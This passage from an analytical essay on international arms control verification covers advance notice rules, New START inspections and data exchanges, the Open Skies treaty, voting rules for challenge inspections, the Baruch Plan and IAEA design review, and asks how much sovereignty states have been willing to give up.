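The treaty did not bind Japan, the country that mattered most. In February 1938 the three governments asked Tokyo whether it was building battleships above their limit of 35,000 tons, and Tokyo refused to say. Japan had already laid the keel of the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons. The three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons that June. Germany accepted similar duties in an agreement with Britain but falsely declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when its true displacement was over 41,000. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that spies could count large warships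 in open yards but could not easily determine their displacement.

The main rules for armies in Europe are in the Vienna Document, a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It is meant to make surprise attack harder, since a large exercise assembles troops, fuel and ammunition much as an invasion would. The rules have become stricter since 1975, when European governments promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lengthened this to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 13,000. Since 1992 a state has had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and to invite foreign observers once it reaches 13,000. Equipment counts separately, so an exercise with 250 tanks requires notice and one with 300 requires observers, however few soldiers take part.

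A government must send information about an exercise once it involves 9,000 troops, and must also admit foreign observers once it involves 13,000. It may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in any three years.

Giving six weeks' notice is a light burden for an exercise that planners have been preparing for a year, but it would defeat the purpose of a drill meant to test whether units can move without warning. The Vienna Document therefore lets a government wait to announce a drill until it begins if the troops themselves had no advance notice. The government need not invite observers to such a drill if it lasts no more than 72 hours.

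### How notice rules fail

On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. The State Department complained that Beijing had given only a few hours' warning and left out key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). Japan urged China to reconsider after receiving its notice, but China went ahead with the launch (MarineLink, *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test*, 2026).

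A few hours' notice may prevent a mistaken retaliation almost as well as a full day's, if the message reaches the radar crews. But it leaves the recipients without time to consult each other, ask questions and send ships to watch. A government that gives notice late can therefore protect itself from the worst misunderstanding while disclosing as little as possible.

China belongs to neither the Hague Code nor any launch agreement with the countries that complained, so it had not broken any promise. In August, 41 governments issued the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice, including the class of missile and the launch window, area and direction. The signatories argued that such notice does "not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". According to nonproliferation.eu,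 China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said his country's earlier notices had been voluntary and created no duty.

A notice can comply with the rules but be too vague to reassure other states. Under the 1988 agreement, a state could in theory declare half an ocean as its impact area. India and Pakistan may each fire several missiles within one announced window, which Pacific Forum warns can raise fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test.

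A rule's membership can overstate its coverage. The Hague Code has 145 members, but most of them have no long-range missiles to launch, and China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel all stay outside it. In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. Deep Cuts' *After the New START treaty* proposes extending the US–Russian and Russian–Chinese agreements to all five permanent members of the Security Council. That would bring in China, the most important absentee, but leave out India, Pakistan and North Korea.

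Advance-notice agreements may also not cover the weapon involved in an incident. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and no country can give advance notice of an accident. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only two days later. Countries would need to make a separate promise to report accidents quickly, like the proposed alerts about AI incidents.

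Governments can avoid obligations by keeping the troop numbers they declare below a threshold. For their Zapad exercise in September 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 short of the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, put the number at more than 100,000. The figures differed partly because the two sides counted different things. The Vienna thresholds apply to troops under a single operational command, so a government can run several exercises at once under separate commands and declare each as small. Western estimates added these exercises together. In 2021 the Russian defence ministry put the total for the next Zapad at about 200,000 people, including 12,800 in Belarus.

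Belarus invited some foreign observers in 2017 on its own terms, which suggests that the organizers objected less to giving notice than to admitting observers who had a right to be there. Missile launches are harder to undercount, because the 1988 agreement applies to "any launch" and a state cannot split one missile among several commands.

The exception for surprise drills has been at least as useful to Russia. In February 2014 Russia ordered a snap inspection of some 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea. In early 2022 it moved troops into Belarus for an exercise that it said was below the Vienna thresholds, although NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, expected about 30,000 Russian soldiers there. Ukraine used a separate Vienna procedure to demand that Russia explain the build-up around Ukraine's borders, and Russia did not answer. On February 24, troops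 who had come to Belarus for the exercise crossed into Ukraine.

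## Data exchanges, overflights and inspections

No outsider had the right to go and count the troops in Zapad 2017. For nine years under the New START treaty, however, American and Russian officers visited each other's bases, chose a nuclear missile and counted the warheads on it. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011.

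### How New START's checks worked

The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Much of the verification system dealt with this gap.

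Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other a database of their forces twice a year. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), it included the total number of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base open to inspection. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between these exchanges, the governments notified each other whenever a weapon moved or changed status, such as when a missile went into storage. Most of these notifications reported something that had already happened, so they count as data exchange rather than advance notice.

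Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, as NTI's *New START Treaty* explains. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, call this the first treaty to provide for a direct count of the warheads on a missile. The 1991 START treaty had allowed 28 inspections a year, but one New START inspection could cover work that had sometimes taken two under the earlier treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

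Ten missiles a year is a tiny sample. Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers in September 2022, so American inspectors could check fewer than one in fifty. However, the hosts had to give a figure for every missile at the base before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose that a state gave false figures for a tenth of its missiles and that inspectors chose ten a year at random. The chance of catching at least one false figure in a year would be

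1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

and over three years it would be about 96%. If only one missile in fifty had a false figure, the chance would be about 18% a year. A small sample can therefore deter cheating on a large scale while exposing very little of the force, but it is poor at catching a few extra warheads.

By February 1, 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) gives these official totals, along with 42 of the twice-yearly data exchanges and 19 meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed treaty disputes. All 328 inspections took place before April 2020. The joint quota for the nine full treaty years up to then was 324, so the two sides seem to have used nearly all the inspections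 they were allowed.

### What New START left secret

New START let both governments keep much about their arsenals secret. Its warhead count covered only deployed long-range weapons. In March 2021 it included 1,357 American warheads out of a stockpile of about 3,800, and 1,456 Russian warheads out of about 4,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). About two-thirds of each stockpile lay outside the count, including all of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Hosts could cover the warheads before an inspection, so that inspectors could count them without studying their design.

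The treaty also provided for an exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side had to hand over recordings of as many launches as it received, up to five a year. The detailed data went only to the other government. Each side could publish its own figures but not the other's database.

Because the quotas were equal, a government that used its inspections to harass the other could expect the same treatment within days. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) records that each side made all 18 of its inspections in 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told reporters that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one about a day later (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). The negotiators also agreed on what inspectors could carry, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive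 tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), so hosts didn't have to worry about what else inspectors might bring.

In return, each government could plan against a narrower range of guesses about the other's forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the negotiations, told the Council that intelligence estimates become less precise without inspections, and that cautious commanders then "probably ask for more stuff".

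### Suspension and expiry

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. A year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that notifications and satellites had provided adequate verification in the meantime.

The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and announced an inspection that August. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The State Department replied that the clause was meant for specific problems at specific sites, and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Consultative Commission, the forum for such disputes, four days before it was due to begin.

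On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The Russian foreign ministry justified the suspension by alleging that the United States had materially breached the treaty and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and ongoing notifications on February 28 but promised to stay within the treaty's caps.

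The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out the American response, which came in stages. At the end of March the United States withheld its own database. In May it voluntarily published its overall totals, a small part of what it was withholding from Moscow. On June 1 it stopped its running notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said that it would not provide telemetry. It described all these countermeasures as reversible.

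Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the cap, so a slight increase would have put it over. In its report on 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the caps on a large scale, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for part of the year. American intelligence could evidently still detect a large build-up without Russia's help. The department acknowledged that even inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

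New START was due to expire in February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe its caps for one more year, without verification. Liang reported that six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the caps as long as the United States did. President Trump wanted a new treaty instead. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, objected that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and said future arms control also had to address China's growing arsenal.

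The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says inspectors are unlikely to return soon. It points to a proposal for the two sides to cooperate in using satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. This would be much less intrusive than inspections, but it would not reveal how many warheads a missile carries.

### From Eisenhower's proposal to the Open Skies treaty

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Much of it would have been, because there was no disarmament agreement for the flights to check. The exchange would also have favored the United States, because the Soviet Union kept secret much of the kind of information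 that was already public in American maps, newspapers and budgets. A year later American U-2 aircraft began flying over Soviet territory without permission, and in 1960 the first American spy satellite sent back photographs.

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. By then satellites had been photographing both superpowers for three decades, so the flights would reveal much less than they would have in 1955. The treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

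The *Treaty On Open Skies*, as reproduced by the Government of Canada (2002), sets a passive quota for each member, which is the number of flights it must accept in a year. A member may not make more flights in total than it has to accept, and any two members have equal rights to fly over each other. The quotas vary roughly with country size. A copy of the annex kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows that Portugal had to accept two flights a year, Ukraine 12, the United States 42, and Russia and Belarus 42 between them.

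A flight goes through these steps:

1. The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice before they arrive.
2. After arriving, they submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. It may cover any point in the country.
3. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may cite weather or safety, but its changes must still leave every point open to observation.
4. If the two sides can't agree within eight hours, the visitors may cancel without using up any of their quota.

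The host can't close an area to protect a secret, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) points out that it can use the notice period to suspend sensitive exercises or other activities. The host can also move a new vehicle indoors before the aircraft arrives, though it can't do the same with a shipyard or a runway.

The host has other protections. It may insist on providing the aircraft itself, or put its own monitors on board. The crew may not circle over one spot or transmit images during the flight. Cameras may have a ground resolution of no better than 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but blurs together objects closer than that. The limits are 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members.

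After the flight, the host receives a copy of the images, and any other member may request one. Sharing gives the information to more governments, but it also lets the host know exactly what those governments have seen. Small states without satellites gain the most, since they can get photographs of a neighbour's army without relying on the United States.

One minor rule uses deemed approval. Each member circulates a list of the people who may take part in its flights, and the others have 30 days to reject a name. A government that doesn't respond in that time has accepted everyone on the list.

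### Restricted areas and the two withdrawals

Members made more than 1,500 flights under the treaty, but Russia and its neighbours argued for years about a few small areas. Flights must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any neighbouring state that has not joined the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and applied the ten-kilometre rule along their borders. Most other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty, and accepting the restriction might have suggested agreement with Russia about the border. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights over its territory.

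In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said a long, winding Polish flight had disrupted civil aviation. The United States regarded the limit as a breach and responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight stops at two air bases. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight near a large military exercise, citing safety.

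The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and left that November after the required six months' notice. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the disputes over Kaliningrad, Georgia and the 2019 exercise. He also complained that Russia had named an airfield in occupied Crimea as a refuelling stop to strengthen its claim to the peninsula, and said Russia appeared to be using images from the flights to select civilian infrastructure as targets for conventional missiles. Several European governments shared the concerns about Russian conduct but regretted the decision because they still found the flights useful.

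Russia objected that the exchange was no longer equal. It could not fly over the United States any more, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the images to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share the images and would still allow flights over American bases in Europe. It said it did not receive adequate assurances, and it left in December 2021.

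The claim that states readily accept overflights is therefore only partly true. The idea took 37 years to become a treaty and another ten to take effect, and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate only when it was already loosening its controls on information. Nearly all the members were in Europe and North America, and China, India and Pakistan never joined. Still, dozens of governments gave up the right to refuse a flight on national security grounds, and most have remained in the treaty without the two largest powers.

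### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Under New START and Open Skies, a government with quota left could simply announce a visit. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests set no quotas for inspections of suspected cheating. Instead, each gives a council of member states a vote on whether a requested inspection goes ahead. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspection proceeds unless the council votes to stop it, while under the nuclear test treaty it proceeds only if the council votes to approve it.

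Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The host may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

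Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection begins only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request.

| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | Test-ban inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the council | 41 | 51 |
| Result if nobody votes | The inspection proceeds | There is no inspection |
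| Smallest group that can block it | 31 members, who must all vote against | 22 members, who need only withhold a yes |
| Smallest group that can make sure of it | 11 members, who need only decline to vote against | 30 members, who must all vote in favour |

This difference can decide the outcome when a council is divided. If a third of each council wanted an inspection, a third opposed it and the rest abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes and only about 14 members would vote against. The test-ban inspection would fail, because approving it takes 30 votes and only 17 members would vote in favour.

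These figures change slightly if both the accuser and the accused sit on the council, because neither may vote. Only 49 members then vote on a test-ban inspection, and 20 of them can block it. On the chemical weapons council, 39 members vote. If stopping an inspection still takes three-quarters of all 41 members, nine can prevent the council from stopping it.

For a state that fears an inspection, the chemical weapons rule has the higher sovereignty cost, because the state must persuade 31 governments to vote within half a day to stop it. Under the test-ban rule, an inspection is blocked if 22 members do not vote for it, whether they are friendly to the state, undecided or slow. China wanted this protection and, in the last weeks of the negotiations, held out for more than the simple majority of 26 in the draft treaty. Raising the requirement to 30 reduced the smallest blocking group from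 26 members to 22.

The value of these rules to a state also depends on which governments have seats. During the test-ban talks, the nuclear powers wanted a formula guaranteeing them seats on the council, but Japan and the non-aligned countries rejected permanent seats, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*. In 2023, members of the chemical weapons organization voted Russia off its council for the first time, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. A government that accepts a voting rule because it expects to have a vote may later lose its seat.

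A test-ban inspection needs votes in favour to start, but once under way it continues by default. The inspectors report within 25 days, and their work then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it, according to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organization set up to run the treaty. Drilling for underground evidence, the most intrusive step, requires 26 votes in favour.

Under both treaties, a host may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, for instance by keeping inspectors away from sensitive equipment, as long as it tries to show its compliance another way. If a state abuses its right to request inspections, the chemical weapons council can consider making it pay part of the cost, and the test-ban council can suspend that state's right to request them.

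Neither rule has had a real test. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the more than two decades after the convention took effect in 1997. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons rather than request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. Nearly every state has accepted a rule that would almost never let it stop a challenge inspection, but no state has had to admit the inspectors. Acceptance of the rule is therefore weaker evidence of what states will tolerate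 than New START's 328 visits.

### Which measures went first

As relations between Washington and Moscow broke down, the two governments dropped the measures in roughly the order the scale from notice to approval suggests. None of these measures let outsiders stop a launch or deployment, so the comparison tests the scale only for how much a state exposes to outsiders, not for how much control it gives them.

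| Measure | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open Skies flights | Inspection from the air | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
| New START inspections | Inspection on site | Both sides paused them in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| New START databases and running notifications | Data exchange | Russia stopped both in February 2023. The United States withheld its database in March and its notifications in June |
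| Missile launch notices | Advance notice | Both sides have apparently continued |

Sovereignty cost is the obvious explanation, and Putin gave a version of it when he announced the suspension. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022. Putin accused the West of helping with the attacks and called it absurd that the same countries now wanted to inspect Russia's defence sites. Coe and Vaynman described this danger, that an inspector may learn how to attack the base. One more visit would probably have taught the Americans little, because their inspectors had been visiting Russia's nuclear bases for years and satellites can photograph bombers parked in the open. But a government at war may not have wanted to take the chance.

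The American record fits the scale less well. The United States withheld its database in March 2023 but kept its bases open to Russian inspectors until June. This was easy to do, because Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020. The pandemic complicates the Russian record too, because it was the original reason inspections stopped, and both governments had gone without them for more than two years before Russia refused to resume.

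Declining benefit explains Open Skies better than New START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that by the time the United States left Open Skies, companies were selling satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, sharper than the treaty allowed. The American government's own satellites were better still. But New START's data and inspections were becoming more valuable to Washington because Russia was close to the warhead cap. Moscow may have seen less benefit in its own visits, since it had gone a long time without requesting one.

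Political signalling best explains the timing of the 2023 suspension. Putin made an end to American support for Ukraine a condition for resuming inspections, although that would not have made them any less intrusive. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that year that Moscow would not discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States. An opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, goes further and treats the suspension as part of a policy of nuclear blackmail.

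However, Russia kept sending launch notices, which it could also have stopped if it had only wanted to alarm Washington. Those notices help protect Russia from mistaken retaliation. Inspections of Russian bases mainly helped the United States, so Russia could withhold them at less risk to itself. Most plausibly, the war in Ukraine led Russia to suspend something, and it chose measures that revealed a lot about its forces but gave it little protection. The scale measures exposure but not protection. With only two governments and one war as evidence, it is hard to say whether exposure or protection mattered more.

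Russia also said it would keep to New START's caps, even though a cap on warheads restricts its forces more directly than any inspection. Once it had ended the checks, it could exceed the caps slightly without proof of a breach. It also had a good reason to avoid an arms race. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if they loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry.

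## Prior approval that states refused or narrowed

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that could have forbidden governments' nuclear projects. It would have run the world's dangerous nuclear plants itself, and governments would have needed its licence for most other nuclear work. None of the checks that the United States and Russia dropped between 2020 and 2023 had let either country forbid the other's projects.

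### What Baruch proposed

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on June 14. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and would inspect and license the rest.

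Under the Baruch Plan, only the Authority could produce fissile material in dangerous quantities or do research on atomic explosives. With a licence, governments and their citizens could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power. The plan allowed the line between dangerous and safe work to move as science advanced, so the list of restricted activities could grow after a state had joined. Baruch named no deadline for decisions on licences, so a state that received no answer would have had to wait.

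Baruch had a practical reason for going beyond inspection. Under a ban on bombs alone, an inspector who found a plant making fissile material would have to work out what the material was for. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

The Commission consisted of the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) sets out what its majority thought necessary at each stage of production:

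| Activity | Control that the Commission considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills | Inspectors with unrestricted access, who weigh and analyse the material themselves |
| Refineries and metallurgical plants | The same, plus a right to shut the plant for clean-up and accounting |
| Small research reactors | A licence and periodic inspection |
| Larger reactors | Licensing, inspection and supervision, with international management in some cases |
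| Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium | Management by the international agency |

The Commission did not trust inspection alone for enrichment and extraction plants, partly because measurements were so imprecise. Inspectors check such a plant by comparing what goes in with what comes out. If a plant produces 500 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure this to within 2%, ten kilograms could go missing every year without showing up in the accounts. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The Commission also thought it almost impossible to detect the secret assembly of a bomb, so it wanted to prevent nations from holding the material itself.

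The Commission considered the work itself too dangerous to leave to national managers, so better instruments would not have changed its recommendation. Baruch also warned that a government might seize one of the Authority's plants and have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted quick punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect a state that broke its promises on atomic energy, and argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Punishable offences would include running a dangerous project without a licence or contrary to the licence's terms.

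The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its production methods only after states had agreed on a system of control and put it into effective operation.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the December vote

The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons before controls. Five days after Baruch's speech, its representative, Andrei Gromyko (1946), proposed a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. States would promise never to use or make the weapons, and would destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. The draft did not provide for inspections, and Gromyko wanted a committee to work on methods of control separately.

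The Commission's scientific advisers made more progress than its diplomats. In September they agreed unanimously that nothing in the known science made effective control technically impossible, though they deliberately left open whether it was politically possible. The Soviet adviser voted for their report but cautioned that most of its conclusions were hypothetical because the committee had so little information.

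On December 20 the Commission accepted the principles of the American plan, and Gromyko took no part in the later drafting. Poland argued that a report was useless until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed. The drafting committee could not agree on the passages that abolished the veto, so it sent them to the full Commission marked as disputed. The cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* describes Poland stalling while the United States pressed for a vote. Australia suggested that the two opponents might abstain and list the passages they disliked.

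They did abstain, and on December 30 the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote settled little because the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the report proposed to abolish.

The vote showed Moscow what to expect from an authority that decided by majority. If the new body's membership had resembled the Commission's, the Soviet Union and Poland would have had two votes out of twelve. The United States could expect to be in the majority, so it risked little by offering to give up its own veto.

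### Separating the Soviet objections

Gromyko answered the report on February 14, 1947, at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947). His speech and later Soviet proposals mix objections to the timetable, the veto, inspection and international management. A negotiator could have met some of these objections without giving up the plan, so they are worth separating.

Gromyko spent most of the speech on the timetable. He argued that the American plan postponed a ban indefinitely while the United States kept producing bombs and using them to pressure other countries. States had banned the use of poison gas in war without first building a system of control, he said, so they could do the same for atomic weapons. Warren Austin, the American representative, replied that the Commission had found peaceful and military production to be identical up to a very advanced stage, so a ban without control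 would leave honest states exposed to cheats.

Each side's timetable required the other to go first. Under the American plan, the Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits and admit foreigners well before the Americans disposed of any bombs. If the transition had four stages, ending with disposal of the bombs, and each stage had a 15% chance of breaking down, the whole process would have about a 52% chance of being completed. If it failed, the Soviet Union could not take back what it had revealed, while the United States would still have its bombs. Under the Soviet draft, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

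The two sides were closer on voting than their argument over the veto suggests. The report denied governments a veto over either the agency's daily work or punishment. Gromyko accepted that a control body, including its inspectors, could make some decisions by majority vote, but insisted that the Security Council keep control of sanctions under the Charter's rules. He thought that removing the great powers' right to block sanctions would treat them as likely violators from the start.

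That veto had limited practical value. The UN Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that a grave enough violation might entitle other states to act in self-defence, which requires no vote. A veto would have shielded the Soviet Union from lawful UN sanctions but not necessarily from an American attack. Baruch therefore gained less by attacking the veto than the attention given to the issue suggested, and he gave Moscow a respectable legal reason to reject his plan.

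The Soviet Union also accepted some inspection, at least on paper. In June 1947 it proposed an international body that would visit declared nuclear plants periodically and carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. It is doubtful how much access inspectors would have had, because the proposal relied on periodic visits, while the Commission's majority wanted guards and inspectors with free access at all times.

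The Soviet proposal of June 1947 still left ownership and management of the plants with national governments, which would also remain free to do their own research. The international commission could make recommendations to them but could not license their work. In a speech on March 5, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947), Gromyko had warned that an international authority with broad powers would interfere in a country's economic life, and that the Soviet Union could not rely on the goodwill of the majority that controlled it.

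In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a ban come first and offered to bring a ban and a control treaty into force simultaneously. The two sides still could not agree, so the timetable was not the only obstacle. International ownership and management were among the main points in dispute. It is less clear whether the Soviet Union objected to licensing itself. In the speech of February 14, Gromyko attacked the authority's right to own and manage plants but did not mention licences. Moscow's own proposals left licensing out, which suggests that it would also have refused a pure licensing scheme.

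The question "who can stop the act, and by what vote?" explains the refusal better than the other six questions for judging a measure. The authority would have had its greatest power over the project the Soviet government most wanted to finish. The first Soviet reactor had started up on December 25, 1946, five days before the Commission's vote. If the authority had refused a plutonium plant, approving every medical and scientific application would not have made up for it.

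The Soviet leaders may instead have refused because they had already decided to build a bomb, which would explain the refusal about as well. In that case they would have refused any plan capable of stopping them, whatever its voting rule, and their willingness to accept inspection would have been partly for show. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes, in introducing a collection of Soviet documents, that Stalin and Foreign Minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. We cannot tell from the public record of the negotiations which explanation is right.

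### What the IAEA can approve

States later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a power of prior approval, but they confined that power to a small part of the world's nuclear work. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and it began work in 1957.

Article XII of its Statute allows the Agency to examine and approve the design of specialized equipment and facilities, including reactors. The Agency may consider only whether the design would further a military purpose, meet health and safety standards and allow effective safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons). It may also approve the method of reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used fuel that separates out plutonium, but may consider only diversion and health and safety.

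The Agency has these rights only over projects it assists and other arrangements where the parties ask it to apply safeguards, and only as far as the rights are relevant to the project or arrangement. In 1959, for example, Japan obtained three tonnes of uranium through the Agency for a research reactor, so it accepted safeguards on the material. A country with its own uranium and engineers could build a reactor without seeking anyone's approval.

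The power is therefore much more like a lender's condition than a licence. If the Agency disapproves of a design, the state can forgo the help, so the sovereignty cost depends on how good its alternatives are. A country with no other supplier might have little choice. Even so, India fought hard over the reprocessing clause during the drafting of the Statute because it feared outside control of its future plutonium supply. The final text lets a state keep the plutonium it needs for research or reactors it names, and requires it to deposit only the excess with the Agency.

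The Agency's 1965 safeguards rules used softer language. They provided for reviewing a major facility's design solely to make sure that safeguards would work there. The Agency still had some leverage over its own projects, since it reviewed the design before approving the project.

### From approving designs to examining them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material in plants it had designed and paid for itself. A right to approve designs would then have covered a country's whole nuclear industry, and countries could no longer have avoided it by refusing aid.

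Governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement for these countries in 1970 and 1971. It is usually called INFCIRC/153, after the number of the Agency document containing it. Under it, a state supplies "design information", which covers a facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the form and flow of its nuclear material, and the procedures for tracking that material. The Agency examines this information to decide where to measure material, when to take an inventory, what records it needs and where to put seals and cameras.

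To limit the state's exposure, the agreement allows the Agency to ask only for the minimum it needs. If a state considers a drawing particularly sensitive, Agency staff must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises rather than take a copy. They may visit the facility to check that the building matches the drawings.

The agreement gives the Agency no right to reject a design or to delay construction while it decides. If the Agency finds that a layout would make safeguards difficult, it can press for changes. If it cannot verify that material is still in peaceful use, its Board of Governors can call on the state to act and can report the matter to the Security Council, but it cannot close the plant.

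The question of who can stop the act explains this change fairly well. Governments had tolerated an approval power over projects they wanted help with, but they did not extend it to plants they could build alone. However, commercial rivalry is nearly as good an explanation. West Germany and Japan were planning to sell nuclear technology abroad and worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants or leak their industrial secrets. The treaty did not require safeguards in the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain, so competitors there might escape the burden. These concerns would have led West Germany and Japan to resist a licensing power even if they had trusted the Agency completely. Commercial rivalry also better explains the agreement's many limits on information.

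It is also possible that the Agency did not need the old power. Article XII was meant to keep international aid out of weapons programmes. Once the treaty had banned these states from making nuclear weapons, the Agency could track the nuclear material and leave engineering decisions to them. Some governments that sold fuel and reactors kept a right of consent over reprocessing in their contracts, so prior approval continued in nuclear trade.

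### How early must a state report a new plant?

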